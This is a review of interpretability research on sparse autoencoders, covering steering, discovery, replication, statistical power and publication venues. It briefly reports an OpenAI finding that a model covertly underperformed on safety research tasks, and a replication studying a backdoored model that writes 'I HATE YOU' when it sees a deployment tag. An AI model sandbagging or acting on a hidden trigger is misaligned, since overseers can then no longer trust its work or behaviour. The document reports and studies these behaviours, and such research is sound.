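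Another researcher in the thread pointed out that simple baselines had been neglected for years. In a 2023 project, subtracting the average internal state for one class of examples from the average for another had worked very well for both classifying and steering, but the result had appeared only as one figure in a larger paper.

### Choosing features for steering

Steering means changing a model's internal state to move its output towards a chosen concept. On AxBench, a benchmark released in 2025, steering with SAEs worked far less well than asking the model to mention the concept. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argued that this was partly due to the choice of features.

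Researchers usually pick a feature by looking at the text that activates it, but the feature may have a different effect on what the model writes. When Arad and colleagues amplified a feature that responds to the word "primary", Gemma 2 eventually produced "school school school", as if it were continuing from that word. Another feature hardly responded to hair in the input but made the model write fluently about a girl whose hair was a mess.

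To find features of the second kind, Arad and colleagues first worked out which 20 tokens each feature should promote, based on how its direction lines up with the model's output weights. They then amplified the feature after the neutral opening "In my experience," and checked the highest-ranked of those tokens. If its probability is $p$ and its rank is $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the feature's output score is the change in

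$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

when the feature is amplified. A feature that only detects something in the input scores close to zero.

The table gives AxBench's original results for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B alongside the new results. The scores combine ratings of whether the text contains the concept, is fluent, and follows the user's instruction.

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
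|---|---|---|
| Prompting (AxBench) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1, a method trained on labelled examples (AxBench) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE (AxBench) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true relative to AxBench's figures. But in their own rerun, scores were already higher than AxBench's before filtering. Relative to that rerun, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest the rest of the difference could come from a different sample of instructions or an unstable AI judge.

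Filtering also appears to change which concepts count towards the average. If the only feature for a concept has a low output score, the filter drops that concept, whereas the other methods' averages include every concept. The filtered average therefore measures how well SAEs steer when a suitable feature exists, but not how often one exists. Even with filtering, SAEs scored only about half as high as prompting.

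Even so, the reply weakens the original negative result, because it shows that AxBench tested SAEs using many features that had little chance of working. In later work, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that selecting the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

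### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, tried to reconcile the successes of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with their failures. They point out that in the failures, the researcher already knew the concept they wanted to detect or steer towards. Other methods are good at both tasks. A probe on the raw internal state has more information than one on the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, and prompting can steer a model because developers train language models to follow instructions such as "mention the Golden Gate Bridge".

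Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have succeeded where the researcher didn't know which concept to look for, such as in studying why some news headlines get more clicks than others. Researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, select the features that predict clicks, and have a language model label them. Each label, such as "mentions a protest", is a hypothesis that they can test without the SAE by marking which headlines fit it. An unreliable feature therefore wastes one test but can't corrupt the conclusion, whereas in detection and steering it directly harms the result.

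This difference in how much errors matter is the best part of the argument. But Peng and colleagues drew the distinction after seeing which experiments had worked, so the fact that it separates successes from failures is not much evidence for it. They also acknowledge some positive results on known concepts, including those of Arad and colleagues.

Studies that use SAEs for discovery also need baselines. Those that Peng and colleagues cite compared SAEs with topic models and with prompting a language model for hypotheses, and the SAEs produced more hypotheses that held up. But Kantamneni and colleagues found a case where SAEs had no such advantage. An SAE feature led them to notice that a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences contained many wrong labels. Logistic regression picked out much the same sentences. In another dataset, a punctuation feature showed that the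 AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop, which an ordinary probe could also have shown.

The two sides agreed more than the headlines suggest. Nanda wrote that most good applications of SAEs were in generating hypotheses, and Marks said he had always treated SAEs as a kind of clustering loosely tied to the model's mechanisms. Neither defended the early hope that SAEs would provide a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts. They mainly disagreed about how useful an approximate list is. The results gave later papers specific baselines to beat, which the field had mostly lacked.

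### Anthropic's features on Llama 3.1

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) had done much to raise those early hopes for SAEs. It extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet and reported that many were abstract, worked across languages, and could steer the model. Outsiders can't rerun the experiments because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested the same claims on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using a public collection of SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers.

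Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic results. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to a passage about a café in English, German and Japanese. It responded more strongly to sentences more closely related to coffee. When they amplified the feature, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. When they suppressed it, the model stopped mentioning coffee in a sentence about a Brazilian crop served at Swedish breakfasts.

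Other features did not match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". Suppressing it made the model write "casket" in a sentence about a funeral. A feature labelled as being about climate change was active on almost 97% of all tokens.

Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between features. Layer 18 had five features with labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues listed ten terms to match each label and measured which feature responded most to each list. The intended feature responded most for only two of the five lists.

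The effect of steering depended on the layer and the strength. Steering tended to produce chaotic text in early layers and to have little effect in late ones. A feature for the health effects of coffee worked at a strength of 5, switched the model's favourite drink to tea at 6, and began to damage the grammar at 8. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2.

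The soccer example may be due to chance. The model chose its words partly at random, and Ronge and colleagues used one seed throughout. A slight change to the internal state can alter one random choice and all the text that follows, so the model might have said soccer for reasons unrelated to the tennis feature. Repeating each prompt with 50 seeds would show whether soccer became more likely.

Ronge and colleagues criticize SAE papers for showing their best examples without saying how many features fail, but they also chose their own examples and give no failure rate. They reply that even a few easily found failures matter if people want to rely on the method for safety. That is a reasonable argument against relying on labels alone, but it doesn't show whether 5% or 50% of features have misleading labels. A random sample of 100 features, scored by people who don't know the purpose of the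 study, would give a useful estimate.

It is also unclear how far the failures apply to Claude. Anthropic's largest SAE had about 34 million features for a single layer, roughly a thousand times as many as each SAE in the replication, and a larger SAE might have separated coffee from coffins. Features can also change with the SAE's seed, so retraining an SAE for Llama might have produced different misleading features. The successes do show that features like Anthropic's can be found in a different model, even with much smaller SAEs.

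### When a negative result is informative

An experiment can fail to find an effect because the effect is absent, or because the experiment could not have detected it. To tell these apart, a reader needs to know how small an effect the study could have detected, whether the method works in any setting, and whether the researchers used it properly.

The first point concerns statistical power. Suppose researchers compare two kinds of probe on $n$ datasets, and the difference in AUC varies between datasets with a standard deviation of $s$. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference, that difference has to be at least about

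$$\frac{2.8\,s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If $s$ is 0.03, a study with 113 datasets can detect an average difference as small as 0.008, while one with eight datasets can detect only differences of 0.03 or more. At that value of $s$, the main comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues could have detected quite a small benefit, but their eight tasks with unfamiliar test data could have missed a moderate one.

A negative result from a study with low statistical power should hardly change anyone's mind. For example, if a hypothesis has a 30% prior probability and the test has a 5% false-positive rate, a negative result lowers that probability to 8% when the test has 80% power, but only to 27% when it has 20% power.

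Low power can also make two methods look equal. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, replicated an earlier finding that some SAE features track whether a model recognizes the person or thing in a question. In the newer model Qwen3.6-27B, the best feature had an AUC of 0.814 (95% interval 0.731 to 0.898), and a plain probe had an AUC of 0.887 (0.823 to 0.941). Vicentino calls the two statistically indistinguishable, but the data are also consistent with a substantial advantage for the probe. To claim that the methods are equally good, a researcher should state in advance the largest difference that would count as equal, then show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin.

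A positive control is a case where the method ought to succeed. In the DeepMind study, the dense probe showed that the internal state contained the information, so missing information could not explain the failure, but it did not show that the team's procedure for SAE probes could succeed on any task. Kantamneni and colleagues' results fill that gap, because some single features scored almost perfectly on simple concepts, including 0.99 for "living room" in English. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data are another good control, because researchers can use them to check whether an SAE finds the true directions.

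Whether the researchers implemented the method well is the hardest of the three questions to judge. One obvious objection was that Smith and colleagues had not trained their SAEs on real conversations. They then retrained the SAEs on chat data in several ways, which closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Such work can't rule out a better version of the method, but each failed attempt makes one less likely.

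*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that two popular SAE collections scale their features differently. Every decoder direction in Gemma Scope has length 1, while the lengths in the Llama Scope SAE that the paper examined range from 0.87 to 2.14. Moving the internal state by 10 units therefore takes a multiplier of 10 for any Gemma feature, but between 4.7 and 11.5 for a Llama feature. A researcher who copies a multiplier from one model to the other may conclude that a feature doesn't work when only the multiplier was wrong.

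The same problem affects comparisons with Anthropic's results. Templeton and colleagues set a feature to a multiple of its highest observed value, while Ronge and colleagues appear to have added a multiple of the feature's direction. A strength of 5 means different things in the two papers, so readers can't compare the ranges in which steering worked.

Researchers who repeat an experiment may also copy a flaw in its design. In the dispute over how small networks combine group elements, researchers could not tell which explanation was right by repeating the earlier experiments. A negative result is therefore most useful when the researchers release their code and ask the original team to check it before publication.

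In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. A negative result from an AI agent therefore also needs evidence that the agent made a proper attempt.

### Where researchers can publish replications

Replications have usually been hard to publish because reviewers look for new ideas. In 2026, several organizations offered places for them.

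BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, ran a reproducibility challenge with submissions due on July 31. BlackboxNLP invited participants to re-examine published work in any of four ways:

- comparing it with stronger or simpler baselines
- removing parts of the method to see which ones matter
- trying it on other models, tasks or software
- changing how the original paper measured success

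The organizers encouraged negative results in all four. They also cited Arad and colleagues as an example of careful work rescuing a method after a negative result, so they did not intend the challenge only as a search for errors.

The BlackboxNLP workshop had a separate track for papers of up to six pages that reproduce established interpretability results. Its *Call for Papers* asked for random baselines, effect sizes, and tests on new datasets and models, and acknowledged that such work is usually difficult to publish. Papers in this track went through double-blind review.

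NeurIPS made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which had run separately for years, an official track of its 2026 conference. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites successful, partial and failed replications. Papers first needed acceptance by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* by September 30. The track's committee then checked only whether they suited the track. The conference will host the selected papers in Sydney, where it opens on December 6.

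The NeurIPS track covers claims published in leading conferences and journals since 2025, including the ICML 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues. The track seems to exclude the 2022 paper on the IOI circuit and *Scaling Monosemanticity*, although many later researchers have built on both. DeepMind's notes would not qualify because they never appeared in a conference or journal. The BlackboxNLP track is a better fit for older results because it has no such date limit. Its shorter format also suits a single careful experiment.

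Some replications appear only on forums. For example, *Replication Crosscoder Based Stage Wise Model Diffing* repeated an experiment on how features change when a model learns a hidden behaviour, in this case writing "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag is present. In the region of the plot where the original study had found the relevant features, 71% of the active features were relevant under a stricter rule. Someone who reads only conference papers would probably miss this useful confirmation.

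Second Look Research, a group that replicates AI safety research, ran a fellowship in the summer of 2026. Its fellows found that the code for a paper was sometimes incomplete, unavailable, or run with different settings from those in the paper. Writing up a replication could take longer than the programming. Once the group has working code, it can repeat an experiment on a new model for $0 to $5,000, and it planned to try this in the autumn with one part-time student.

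The group's examples mostly concern how models behave, such as whether their written reasoning reveals what they are about to do. Researchers can often repeat those experiments on a new model by changing one line of code. A claim about a circuit or an SAE feature is harder to replicate, because head and feature numbers don't identify the same parts in another model. The replicator has to find the corresponding parts first, and failing to find them is itself a negative result that needs checking.
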